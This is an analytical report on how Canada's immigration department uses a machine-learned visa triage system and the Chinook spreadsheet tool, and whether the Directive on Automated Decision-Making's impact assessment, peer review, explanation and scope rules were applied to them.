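# Canada's visa triage system and the Chinook tool under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making

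## What the directive requires, and the 2018 report that called for safeguards

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal department that decides who may visit, study, work or settle in Canada, uses two pieces of software to help handle visitor applications. The triage system sorts applications using rules that a machine learned from past cases, and approves part of the assessment in routine ones. Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel, shows officers application data in a spreadsheet and helps them record decisions and reasons. Since April 2019, federal departments have had to follow the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal rule on assessing, explaining and monitoring systems that make or assist decisions about people. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run.

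IRCC maintains that its triage system met the directive's requirements and that those requirements never applied to Chinook. Critics, many of them immigration lawyers, say the safeguards did not cover the parts of the process that matter most to refused applicants. The two sides disagree largely about what counts as assisting a decision, and from what date.

### From application to decision

Citizens of many countries need a temporary resident visa (TRV) before they can travel to Canada as visitors. The applicant fills in a form, usually online, pays a fee, and sends evidence of the trip's purpose, the money to pay for it, and a job or family at home. Most also give fingerprints and a photograph. An IRCC officer then decides whether the applicant meets the conditions of the visa (eligibility) and whether something else, such as a criminal record or a security concern, bars entry (admissibility).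 Failing either test is enough for a refusal.

Much of the trouble comes from an eligibility condition in the Immigration and Refugee Protection Regulations, which requires applicants to establish that they will leave Canada by the end of their authorised stay. Officers commonly refuse applications because they are not satisfied of this. No document can prove what an applicant will do, so officers infer it from family ties, work, savings, past travel and the stated reason for the visit. Two careful officers can read the same file differently, and a careless refusal can end with the same stock phrase as a well-reasoned one.

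A refused applicant cannot appeal. They can apply again or ask the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge checks whether the officer's decision was reasonable and fair but does not re-decide the application. Software can affect an application by sorting it before an officer opens it, or by arranging what the officer sees on the screen while working on it.

### The warning in *Bots at the Gate*

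In *Bots at the Gate*, Gill and Molnar (2018) gave an early, detailed warning about such software. The report was produced by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which studies digital technology and human rights, and the law faculty's International Human Rights Program. Working largely from outside government, they analysed public statements, records, policies and drafts from IRCC and the Treasury Board Secretariat, and compared Canada with Australia and the United Kingdom. The two bodies had filed 27 access to information requests in February 2018 and were still waiting for answers when the report came out that September.

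Gill and Molnar concluded from this material that Canada had been introducing automated decision-making experiments in immigration since at least 2014. Some of these experiments automated tasks that officials already did, and others supported the evaluation of immigrant and visitor applications. Recent announcements suggested wider use, including to judge whether a marriage was genuine or whether a person should be labelled a "risk". *Federal use of A.I. in visa applications could breach human rights* (2018), a Canadian Press story in CFJC Today, reported that officials had launched two pilots earlier that year to sort TRV applications from China and India. In April, IRCC had also begun asking companies about machine learning for two last-resort routes: applications to stay on humanitarian and compassionate grounds, and assessments of the danger a person would face after removal from Canada.

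Non-citizens often have weaker legal protection and less access to legal expertise than citizens, so a mistake is less likely to come to light and can do more harm, including unjust deportation. An automated system may use appearance, religion or travel patterns as proxies for the relevant facts, which would build stereotypes into a tool that looks neutral. It may also miss the individual details that many immigration and refugee claims depend on. On these grounds, Gill and Molnar concluded that automation without safeguards threatened the human rights to privacy, due process and freedom from discrimination.

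Courts already correct bad decisions by officials, but Lisa Austin, a law professor who advised on the report, argued that existing law would not be enough for AI. In the International Human Rights Program's press release, *Canada's Adoption of AI in Immigration Raises Serious Rights Implications* (2018), she said the law has many ways to deal with the frailties of human decision-making, but "the old processes will not work in this new context". On this view, safeguards had to be in place before the government adopted AI.

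The argument is weak evidence about the China and India pilots. Gill and Molnar lacked the documents that might have shown which data the pilots used or whether anyone had lost a visa because of them, and they claimed that automation "threatens" rights. Their argument makes a much stronger case for disclosure. If researchers who had filed 27 formal requests could not get answers, a refused applicant abroad had little hope of learning what software had done with their file.

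Mathieu Genest, a spokesman for the immigration minister, replied that IRCC used the technology only as a "sorting mechanism" to identify standard applications quickly and flag complex ones for review. He said that officers always made the final decision on whether to deny a visa, and that the department would assess the pilots before considering other countries. The government said that it had approached companies only for a tool to help officials manage litigation and develop legal advice. Genest's assurance about final decisions covered only refusals, so it left open how much of an approval the software might handle. It also did not address the concern that flagging an application as complex could influence how an officer reads it.

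Gill and Molnar made seven recommendations. They wanted the government to publish, and keep up to date, a detailed account of every automated decision system in immigration, to adopt a binding government-wide standard that also covered systems already in use, and to freeze new systems until existing ones complied with it. They also called for an independent oversight body, a public method for deciding which kinds of decision suit experimental automation, open source code by default with limited exceptions for privacy and national security, and a task force of officials, academics and civil society groups.

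Work on a binding directive had begun before Gill and Molnar's report appeared, though the report may have strengthened the case for one. The Treasury Board had released a white paper on responsible AI that April, and CFJC Today noted that officials were consulting on a draft directive when the report came out.

### What departments have to do

Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board, launched the directive on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It is government policy, not a statute. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies describe the possible sanctions in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a consultation paper written before the April 2023 amendments.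 The sanctions range from extra training to financial penalties for officials and limits on an institution's authority. At the time of that review, the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive, and departments had published only five impact assessments.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* broadly defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", whether it uses simple rules, regression or neural networks. For every system within the directive's scope, the April 2023 text requires a department to test the data and the underlying model for unintended bias before launch, consult its lawyers from the concept stage, monitor outcomes on a schedule, offer people whatever recourse the law gives them, and publish information on how well the system works.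 The department must also complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), the questionnaire that determines the rest of its obligations.

The current AIA has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. Questions on data carry the most risk points (55), followed by those on impact (52). The type of decision accounts for 8. A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more); otherwise, the score stays the same. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

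That deduction can move a system down a level. A risk score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which is Level III. The deduction reduces it to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. The same happens to any risk score from 87 to 99. The department fills in the questionnaire itself and is instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know an answer, which on a risk question means the option for the lowest risk.

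A department completes the AIA at the start of design and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The table gives the score bands and the main duties at each level under the April 2023 text.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely impact | Little or none; reversible and brief | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | Very high; irreversible and perpetual |
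| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert, or specifications in a peer-reviewed journal | As Level II | At least two experts, or specifications in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus a public account of the system, its training data and any reviews | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Explanation to the client with any denial of a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
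| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | Human intervention during the process and a human final decision | As Level III |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The most important line in the directive is between Levels II and III. At Levels I and II, the directive permits decisions with no direct human involvement, and nobody at the top of the department has to approve the system. The peer review is also less independent than its name suggests, because at Level II the single reviewer can be another government expert or a contractor. Departments must explain denials, so a department that uses software only to approve people has little to explain to individual applicants. Bitar and colleagues also pointed out that the directive required a "meaningful explanation" without defining one. The April 2023 amendments strengthened the provisions on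 explanation, bias testing and data, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). From then on, departments also had to publish the AIA and the peer review, or a summary of the review, before launching a system.

*Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025) dates the text now in force to June 2025, after a fourth review. The consultation draft for that review, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed testing for human rights infringements and logging complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which a person overrode the system. Before launch, departments would also send the Secretariat a summary of how the system was fair and met the directive. The current AIA guidance cites a reporting clause with the same number as this proposal, which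 suggests that it was adopted. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a guide from a digital services company, says that deputy ministers must now authorise Level II systems as well as Level III, and that systems older than 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

### Which systems fall under the directive

These duties apply only to systems within the directive's scope, and the wording of the scope clause has changed. Until April 2023, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) covered any system, tool or statistical model "used to recommend or make an administrative decision about a client". An administrative decision is one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The 2023 text covers anything "used to make an administrative decision or a related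 assessment about a client". It also removed the restriction to external services, which brought in decisions about the government's own staff.

The older scope clause was hard to reconcile with the definition of an automated decision system. A tool that helped an officer decide but recommended nothing "assisted" judgment under the definition, yet arguably did not "recommend or make" a decision under the scope clause. Whether the directive covered such a tool before 2023 depends on whether the new wording extended the rule or only clarified it. The evidence leans towards clarification. Bitar and colleagues proposed to "expand" the scope to internal services but to "clarify" that it included systems supporting administrative decisions, and they described the directive then in force as covering systems that "render or inform" decisions. The official notice of the amendments also lists internal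 services as the expansion. However, the consultation paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the government's official view, and a department reading the old clause literally could reasonably have argued that it did not cover such a tool.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its June 2025 version, treats a system as in scope if it makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even where an officer makes the final decision. Providing information to the officer is enough to count as support. The guide lists assessing eligibility and admissibility for entry to Canada as an example of an administrative decision, so visa officers' decisions clearly qualify.

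Several of the examples of systems in scope come close to visa processing:

- triaging applications by complexity, using criteria that a machine defined;
- generating a score, classification or assessment of a client;
- summarising client information so that an officer can determine eligibility;
- presenting an officer with information from multiple sources, for instance by matching data;
- recommending one or more options to the decision-maker.

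The directive excludes work that takes no judgment, such as triage by rules already in legislation (age or province of residence, for example), checks that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, cost calculations from published prices, and email spam filtering. The test is whether the system replaces or assists "human judgment, discretion or critical thought". Using simple technology does not exempt a tool if people used their own judgment to write its rules.

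The directive applies to systems that a department developed or procured after 1 April 2020. Under the guide, it also covers an older system if the department significantly modifies it, meaning a change to its scope or functionality that could affect the decision. Better analytical capabilities, a new population of clients or use in a different service would count. Routine maintenance, security patches, a change of hosting and minor retraining of a model would not. The visa pilots began about two years before the cut-off, with applicants from two countries. Under the guide's test, extending such a system to applicants from other countries changes the population of clients and makes it a new system. The 2021 and 2023 versions of the directive contain the cut-off but not the modification rule, though both require a department to update an existing AIA when a system's functionality or scope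 changes.

### What became of the seven recommendations

The directive gave Gill and Molnar the binding, government-wide standard they had asked for, but it did not cover systems already in use. This exempted the experiments that had prompted their report, unless IRCC later changed them enough to bring them under the directive. The directive also did not impose the freeze they had asked for. Departments could keep building and buying systems during the one-year grace period, and any they finished in that time were exempt.

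The directive only partly met the report's recommendation on disclosure, which called for a complete account of automation in immigration. Outsiders can learn from a published AIA that a system exists and roughly how it works, which is far more than the 2018 access requests had yielded by the time of the report. But AIAs cover only systems that a department accepts are in scope, and each describes a single system. A general list came later, separately from the directive, and the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* page now links to this register of AI systems in use across the government.

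The AIA also takes the place of the public method that Gill and Molnar wanted for deciding where automation is suitable, but it ranks systems by risk and attaches conditions to them. No score rules a system out, and the Treasury Board may approve even a Level IV system. The 2023 text required departments to release government-owned source code unless it processed highly classified data or would be exempt under access to information law. Departments did not have to publish proprietary software, but they had to obtain and safeguard every released version, and the government had to keep the right to test the software and to let outside parties audit it. The 2024 draft omitted the duty to release code. The directive created no task force.

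The largest omission is independent oversight. The department that wants the system scores its risk, picks the peer reviewers from the permitted categories and monitors the results. The federal Chief Information Officer's staff, who work within the Treasury Board Secretariat, oversee compliance, but they also maintain the questionnaire and help departments answer it. Outside reviewers examine systems at Level II and above, but the directive gives them no power to stop a launch or investigate a complaint. The compliance summary in the 2024 draft would also go to the Secretariat.

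## Did the safeguards reach the visa triage system?

### From the China pilot to worldwide use

IRCC built the triage system to cope with rising numbers of visitor applications. In 2017, its senior managers approved a plan to use machine learning to generate "if-then" rules for them, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The system began handling online applications from China in April 2018 and from India later that year. The two countries sent the most applications, so they offered the most data to learn from. Their combined share was 52% in 2018, according to *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021). Only about 22 of the 198 officials Nalbandian approached agreed to an interview, but IRCC reviewed and approved the resulting diagram of the process.

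In January 2022, IRCC updated the China and India models and added a third model to cover all other countries, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. IRCC (2022) announced that the system had by then helped to sort and process more than a million applications. The China and India pilots predated the directive's cut-off of April 2020, so IRCC had not needed an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) for them.

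### How the system sorts an application

The triage system first checks each application against rules that officers wrote. IRCC's Beijing office based the rules for the China pilot on statistics, trends and past cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a summary by the law firm Meurrens Law of records released under access to information law. The rules flag applications with signs of ineligibility or inadmissibility, such as possible criminality, and those that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. An officer handles the flagged applications in the ordinary way.

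The remaining applications go through rules that statistical software learned from past decisions. The software builds a decision tree, which splits past applications by a series of either-or questions until each falls into a final group, called a leaf. If officers approved nearly everyone in a leaf, the answers leading to it can serve as a rule for approving new applicants. IRCC uses a confidence threshold to judge whether a rule leads to the same outcome reliably enough.

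The system then sorts applications into three tiers. It approves eligibility in Tier 1, the simplest cases, and leaves eligibility in Tiers 2 and 3 to officers. In every tier, an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision.

According to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, IRCC keeps the actual rules secret to prevent fraud, so the figures for the following two applicants are invented. Ana has visited Canada twice in the past six years, left on time and now wants to see her daughter again. No officer rule applies to her application. Her leaf contains 2,000 past applicants, of whom officers approved 1,980, or 99%. If the threshold is 98%, the system finds her eligible. An officer checks her admissibility and issues the visa without reassessing her savings or her reasons to go home. Ana resembles IRCC's example of a routine case, a visitor it approved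 in the past ten years.

Kofi is 26, has just started a job and has never travelled abroad. He wants to attend his sister's wedding. No officer rule applies to him either, but officers approved only 380 of the 500 past applicants in his leaf, or 76%. The system sends his file to an officer without deciding his eligibility. Most people in his leaf got their visas, so his tier does not predict refusal. But he may wait longer than Ana, and he must convince an officer that he will leave Canada on time, which the system accepted in her case.

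During the pilot, IRCC told officers not to reopen eligibility in Tier 1 unless the admissibility or passport check turned up something relevant. Nalbandian warned that this could make officers complacent about the system's mistakes. To catch such mistakes, IRCC gave 10% of each day's Tier 1 applications to officers who did not know that the system had approved them. Up to 19 February 2020, the officers agreed with the system 99% of the time.

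That is good evidence that the system rarely approved people whom officers would have refused. It doesn't measure the opposite error, because the check left out applicants like Kofi whom the system had declined to approve. The check also uses officers' judgment as the correct answer. If officers had favoured some groups in the past and still did, the system could copy that preference and score 99%.

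### IRCC's case that it complied

IRCC published the AIA on 21 January 2022, three days before announcing the worldwide expansion. The result was Level II, or moderate impact. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, had reviewed the method in 2018 and called it "excellent".

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study of the AIA and the peer review, found that the Council had praised the decision tree for its transparency but had also recommended trying more complex methods, including neural networks. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Someone who had worked on the pilot told Nalbandian that the opaque methods performed only slightly better.

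IRCC's main argument is that the automation can only help applicants. The system cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, so an officer assesses anyone it does not approve, as officers did for all applicants before 2018. According to the AIA, officers do not know the triage rules or see the system's analysis, so a low ranking should not affect how they read a file.

Lawyers also assess each rule's implications under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, migration officers check that it is relevant to the visa's requirements, and data analysts check that it groups applications consistently. For the pilot, a Director General, a senior official, approved the officer-written rules and became the decision-maker of record for every automatic approval of eligibility, so an identifiable person was responsible for them.

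In 2023, an MP asked departments about their compliance with the directive. IRCC's reply, *Q-1772* (2023), listed seven published AIAs, all at Level II, four of them for systems that used AI. The department said that neither it nor any employee had been found in breach of the directive. It also reported a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the latest Management Accountability Framework report, an internal government assessment of how departments are run. IRCC had published more AIAs than any other federal institution, and it has since published others.

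IRCC did more than many departments by choosing a method that people can inspect and keeping an officer in every visa decision. Its clean record is weaker evidence that the safeguards worked, because the directive has no independent inspector who might have found a breach. A perfect score for completing the required steps also does not show whether those steps tested the right things.

### What Level II does not guarantee

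IRCC's most important safeguard is that an officer makes the final decision, but this is the department's choice and not a Level II requirement. In IRCC's emergency travel programme for Ukrainians, also rated Level II, software approved eligibility, recorded admissibility and made the final decision to approve in some cases. IRCC would have to update the AIA before automating visitor visas in the same way. If the result stayed at Level II, the directive's rules on human involvement would not prevent that automation.

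The AIA also gives outsiders little information for checking the Level II result. Das and colleagues point out that only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation. They found little in the answers about which features the system uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects outcomes. IRCC reported that it had processes for testing for bias and logging overrides, but repeatedly noted that the supporting documents were not public.

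IRCC rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only positive decisions. The rating is reasonable if the system affects only the applicants it approves, but it would be too low if sorting also lengthened the wait for other applicants or made officers more suspicious of them.

Hiding the system's analysis from officers reduces that second risk but cannot remove it. An officer who receives a file with eligibility still undecided may infer that the system did not consider it routine. IRCC evidently takes this possibility seriously, because it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, argued in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that officers who see a file flagged as high-risk tend to look for reasons to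 refuse it. Her argument applies to the triage system only if officers can work out how it ranked a file. IRCC has published no test of whether they can, or whether doing so changes their decisions.

### A 2018 review of a system that expanded in 2022

The peer review is the weakest part of IRCC's case. The National Research Council completed it before the directive existed and more than three years before the system covered applications worldwide. IRCC acknowledges part of this problem in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), which says the review "does not cover all considerations" under the directive.

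The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive requires experts to review "the automated decision system", which includes its rules and data as well as its method. IRCC could argue that the method has not changed, since it says all three models work in the same way, but the rules and data would still need review. The third model covers applicants from every country except China and India. Some of these countries send few applications, so rules learned from the combined data might work poorly for them, a problem that a review from 2018 could not have examined.

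The 2023 amendments gave existing systems until 25 April 2024 to meet the updated requirements on peer review, bias testing and explanation, according to the Government of Canada's comparison of the old and proposed texts. The Open Government Portal shows that IRCC modified the AIA record in January 2025, but the record still describes only the 2018 review, which is hard to excuse as a transitional problem. IRCC has published a peer review for its newer work permit model, so it could presumably publish one for the triage system.

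Nalbandian also objected that when a federal agency reviews a federal department, the government is assessing itself. The directive allows this at Level II, so the objection is a criticism of the rule, not evidence that IRCC broke it. The Council concentrated on how IRCC had built the model and did not examine in depth how officers made decisions after the sorting, which is what a refused applicant would first complain about.

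### Who explains the system's part in a refusal?

At Level II, the duty to explain covers denials, which the triage system never issues. On a narrow reading, IRCC therefore has to give refused applicants the officer's reasons but does not have to explain how the system sorted their applications. It would have nothing to explain to Ana, who was not refused, and if an officer refuses Kofi, it would have to give him only the officer's reasons.

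There is a good argument for a broader reading. The directive requires departments to explain how they made a decision as well as why, and the Government of Canada's scope guide treats automation at any stage as part of the decision-making process. If the system put Kofi in a slower or more closely examined group, that is part of how IRCC reached its decision. But the directive does not expressly require a department to disclose an earlier automated step when an officer later refuses the application, and in practice IRCC follows the narrower reading. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether triage played a role. She also said applicants have no formal way to challenge their classification.

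IRCC has improved its explanations in other respects. Since July 2025, it has sent officers' decision notes with the refusal letters for some temporary resident applications, according to its *Modernizing Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada System for Clients* (2025). These notes can show Kofi why the officer doubted him, but not how the system ranked him, because IRCC keeps that analysis from the officer to guard against biased decisions.

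IRCC knew about the related problem of notice from the start. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2020) for the China pilot identified nine privacy risks, including some about giving applicants appropriate notice. IRCC said it had resolved them or had a plan to. Its web pages now describe the system in general terms, which helps readers who find them but does not tell applicants what happened to their own files.

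### Triage tools with no impact assessment

The overseas TRV system has an AIA, but several of IRCC's other sorting tools do not. In IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the AIA column reads "Not required" for the tools that triage study permit, seasonal agricultural worker and Global Skills Strategy work permit applications, and visitor visa applications made inside Canada. All four use only rules that officers wrote. IRCC's stated reason is that a tool needs no AIA if it does not "recommend or make an administrative decision about a client".

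That closely follows the directive's old scope clause, but under the Government of Canada's guide to the current clause, rules that people wrote using their own judgment can be in scope. In IRCC's study permit example, a less complex file might come from an applicant under 21 with all the required documents and no adverse information. Someone had to decide that these features make a case simple, which looks like the kind of judgment the guide describes.

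The guide does not fully settle the question. Its two examples of triage use machine-defined criteria and rules already in legislation, and officers' own ideas about complexity fall between the two. Some of the tools may also be old enough to be exempt from the directive, but IRCC does not give that reason for them, as it does for its electronic travel authorisation system. The better reading is that IRCC should assess at least the tools that sort applicants by complexity. Its own briefing for the minister supports this reading, because it says that IRCC conducts AIAs for "all automated systems that support officer decision-making", whether or not they use AI.

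### What applicants say on Reddit

Das and colleagues compared these official documents with applicants' discussions. On 23 September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They used software to group similar posts, then read the relevant groups closely. Only three of the 42 groups dealt specifically with TRVs: one on reasons for refusal, one on delays, and one on when and how to apply. Together they contained roughly 160 posts, about 5% of the collection.

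The paper takes its title from one of them. The writer's friend had applied for a transit visa to spend about four hours in Canada between flights and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The officer refused the visa, finding the friend's finances insufficient for the trip. The writer asked, "Is this not enough?" Other users answered such questions with guesses based on their own cases.

Das and colleagues used the documents and posts to identify three gaps, which they call asymmetries. The epistemic asymmetry is that reviewers can inspect the decision tree, while applicants guess how much money or property will satisfy an officer. The jurisdictional asymmetry is that IRCC presents the process as uniform, but applicants believe that their passport, their visa office or an existing American visa affects their chances. The temporal-relational asymmetry concerns delay. IRCC classes the system's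 effects as moderate and reversible, but a visa that arrives after a wedding or a birth has lost much of its value.

The study is much stronger evidence that applicants were confused than that the algorithm harmed them. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and the researchers could not recover deleted posts. They present the posts as individual accounts, not as a measure of public opinion. Nobody in the discussions could see how the system had ranked them, so no post can show that triage caused a refusal or a delay. One of the posts quoted on delay concerns a second permit for a job offer, not a visit. The transit passenger's question was about an officer's judgment of money, so publishing the decision tree would not have answered it.

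The finding about knowledge is the strongest because it does not depend on the sample. An applicant who read all of the AIA and the peer review would still not know which features count as routine. The criticism of the AIA about waiting also holds, even if the triage system causes none of the delay, because a delayed visa can cause harm that eventual approval does not reverse.

### Approval rates, delay and nationality

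Automatic approval appears to change few outcomes directly, based on IRCC's own figures. If officers would have approved 99% of Tier 1 applicants anyway, the system adds about one approval for every hundred people in that tier. Its direct benefit to them is mostly a faster decision. Any large effect on approval rates would have to come from Tiers 2 and 3, where the 99% figure does not apply.

According to Meurrens Law, released records include approval rates for each tier from the launch to 28 January 2020. These rates cover only the pilots. Lower rates in Tiers 2 and 3 would not prove bias, because the system is designed to separate likely approvals from less certain ones. A useful test would compare similar applicants before and after triage began, or send some Tier 2 and 3 files to officers who did not know the files' tier. IRCC has not published either kind of test for the worldwide system.

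The evidence on delay is similarly one-sided. In *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), IRCC told a parliamentary committee that officers and the system together can assess the eligibility of routine files 87% faster. That figure covers one step of the process, so routine applicants do not necessarily wait 87% less. IRCC argues that the time saved lets officers concentrate on complex files, which could shorten the wait for people like Kofi too, but it has not published waiting times by tier that would show whether this happened.

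IRCC has separate models for China, India and the rest of the world, so nationality clearly matters to the system's design. When IRCC extended the pilot to India, it reviewed the rules and variables for that country separately, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2020). Separate models may be fairer than a single one if applicants' circumstances differ between countries, but they also meant that applicants from other countries waited almost four years for access to automatic approval. IRCC has not disclosed whether the third model uses nationality as a variable, or what share of each country's applicants reaches Tier 1.

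A system that approves people but never refuses them can still discriminate. Suppose officers had wrongly refused many honest applicants from one country. Fewer of its citizens would have a record of past visits, and the decision tree would associate applications like theirs with refusal. Even if every rule looked neutral, the system would then send more of them to officers while quickly approving applicants from favoured countries.

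There is some reason to worry about the decisions such systems learn from. According to New Canadian Media, a parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias had contributed to low study permit approval rates among French-speaking Africans, which had fallen as low as 27%. Study permits are a different programme, so this does not show that visitor visa decisions were biased or that the triage system learned from biased ones. But it makes IRCC's use of past decisions as a benchmark harder to accept without published tests.

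IRCC replies that it trains officers to assess everyone fairly "regardless of country of origin". It also says that experts check the rules for discriminatory effects and that it carries out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a federal method for studying how a policy affects different groups. Das and colleagues found that the AIA mentions bias testing by gender but contains little about nationality or wealth. New Canadian Media reported that no independent review had examined whether the triage system produces uneven results.

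## Is Chinook an automated decision system?

IRCC accepts that its triage system is an automated decision system, but not that Chinook is one, although officers can use Chinook on applications they go on to refuse. The disagreement is over whether a tool can assist an officer's judgment without recommending anything.

### What Chinook does

IRCC employees created Chinook to process applications faster, as Balakrishnan reported in *NDP calls for independent ombudsperson at IRCC* (2021). Thibault Camara, a witness who criticised the tool before MPs, said IRCC had used it since 2018, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

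The Global Case Management System (GCMS), IRCC's official database of applications and decisions, spreads each application across several screens, which can be slow to load. Chinook shows the same data in one spreadsheet. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, the tool stores no client information, and officers must still record every decision in GCMS.

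IRCC built Chinook in modules. The file management module arranges applications by their status in GCMS. The indicator module holds keywords and trends that officers have submitted, and alerts other officers when an application they are handling matches one. Other modules support the work before and after a decision. The tool also helps officers prepare their reasons, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

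Some indicators warn of a concern, while others mark an application that may need a quick answer, such as IRCC's examples of travel for a conference or wedding. Kofi, the invented applicant who wants to attend his sister's wedding, might benefit from the second kind, but he could also match a warning. IRCC does not release the keywords because it says they could help people commit fraud, and it keeps no global statistics on their use. The GCMS notes on each application should show any match, or "N/A" if there was none.

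In December 2020, IRCC measured Chinook's performance in a sample of overseas offices and found an efficiency gain of 18–30%. If this means that officers completed 18–30% more applications in the same time, a ten-minute review would now take 7.7 to 8.5 minutes. IRCC attributes the gain to less waiting for slow systems and shorter application reviews. In its briefings, IRCC does not give the sample size or say whether approval rates changed, so the figure is evidence of speed but not of decision quality.

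### IRCC's position

IRCC describes Chinook as a way of displaying information. The tool uses no artificial intelligence or advanced analytics for decision-making, has no built-in decision-making algorithms, and neither makes nor recommends decisions. An officer makes each decision and supplies the rationale, and IRCC says that using Chinook does not make the review less thorough. The triage system runs independently of Chinook. In 2022, IRCC told MPs that Chinook was "not a mandatory tool".

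IRCC has since changed its wording in ways that matter to this defence. In March 2022 and again in *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2023), it assured MPs that officers review "all client-submitted information". *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) omits the word "all", as well as an earlier assurance that officers do not use indicators to sort applications. These changes may be only editorial, and they do not prove that officers work differently. But if officers read everything an applicant sends, what the spreadsheet leaves out matters much less, so IRCC should say whether the original assurance still holds.

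### The critics' case

Some critics have called Chinook artificial intelligence. According to openparliament.ca, immigration lawyer Wei William Tao told MPs that Chinook "runs on automated processes and is artificial intelligence", and asked for an AIA and an independent race equity review. IRCC's descriptions do not support that label, since a spreadsheet that matches keywords typed in by officers has not learned anything from data. But Tao's request does not depend on Chinook being AI. The directive covers simple rules as well as AI, and IRCC has published AIAs for systems that do not use AI, so its reply that Chinook contains no AI does not settle whether the directive applies.

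Other witnesses said that Chinook had changed the results. One told MPs that it apparently led to more refusals "with no need to justify them", in testimony on openparliament.ca. Camara said that Chinook had not kept officers' notes or required them to look at applicants' evidence, and wanted IRCC to stop using it at once. But a witness who appeared alongside Tao told MPs that it was "not clear" whether Chinook had affected acceptance rates, according to openparliament.ca, and called for IRCC to produce the data. This more cautious view fits the evidence better, because refusals can also rise when the applicants or the policy change, and IRCC has not published a comparison of similar applications handled with and without the tool. IRCC may have the records to make that comparison if some officers chose not to use Chinook.

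In *Drawing the Line*, the immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2026) concedes that Chinook may not be a predictive model but argues that the label is irrelevant. He says IRCC has long treated its software as "operational" because a person signs the final decision, and has therefore seen less need for transparency, consultation or legislation. But he argues that risk indicators, case summaries, refusal templates and tools like Chinook affect what an officer notices and how the officer organises the reasons, which blurs the line between "operational" and "decisional" tools. Bellissimo would instead ask whether a tool influences the officer's reasoning. He wants legislation on decision-support systems, independent audits with public findings, and consultation before IRCC designs a tool.

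This argument explains how Chinook could affect decisions without recommending refusals. Suppose Kofi's employer has written a letter confirming that his job will be waiting for him, but the spreadsheet shows only his age, his recent start date and his lack of travel. An officer who relies on the spreadsheet sees three reasons to doubt that he will return and misses the letter, which is a reason to think he will. That officer could reach a different decision from one who opens the letter, even if nobody has written a biased rule.

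Influence alone is too broad a test, though, because the order of questions on the application form and the layout of GCMS also influence officers. The law firm BCF (2024) also asked whether sorting files by "complexity" is a form of recommendation, but that concern applies more to the triage system than to Chinook, which IRCC says arranges files by status.

### What IRCC's 2026 AI strategy covers

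Bellissimo was responding to IRCC's first AI strategy, which Moosapeta and Shank covered on 24 February in *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (2026). The strategy divides IRCC's uses of AI into three tiers. "Everyday" uses are low-risk administrative tasks outside the decision-making process, such as triaging applications, creating summaries and producing documents. "Program" uses carry medium risk and inform decision-makers, for instance by identifying anomalies, matching data, making assessments or flagging simple files for a quick decision. IRCC does not currently aim to adopt "experimental" uses, such as forecasting immigration flows.

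IRCC also promises that its tools will not refuse applications or recommend refusal, that no AI system will run autonomously, and that people will have clear ways to challenge outcomes. Bellissimo welcomed the tiers as an implicit admission that some tools influence decisions without making them. He also welcomed them as a public standard for judging IRCC later, but pointed out that an internal policy is not a law.

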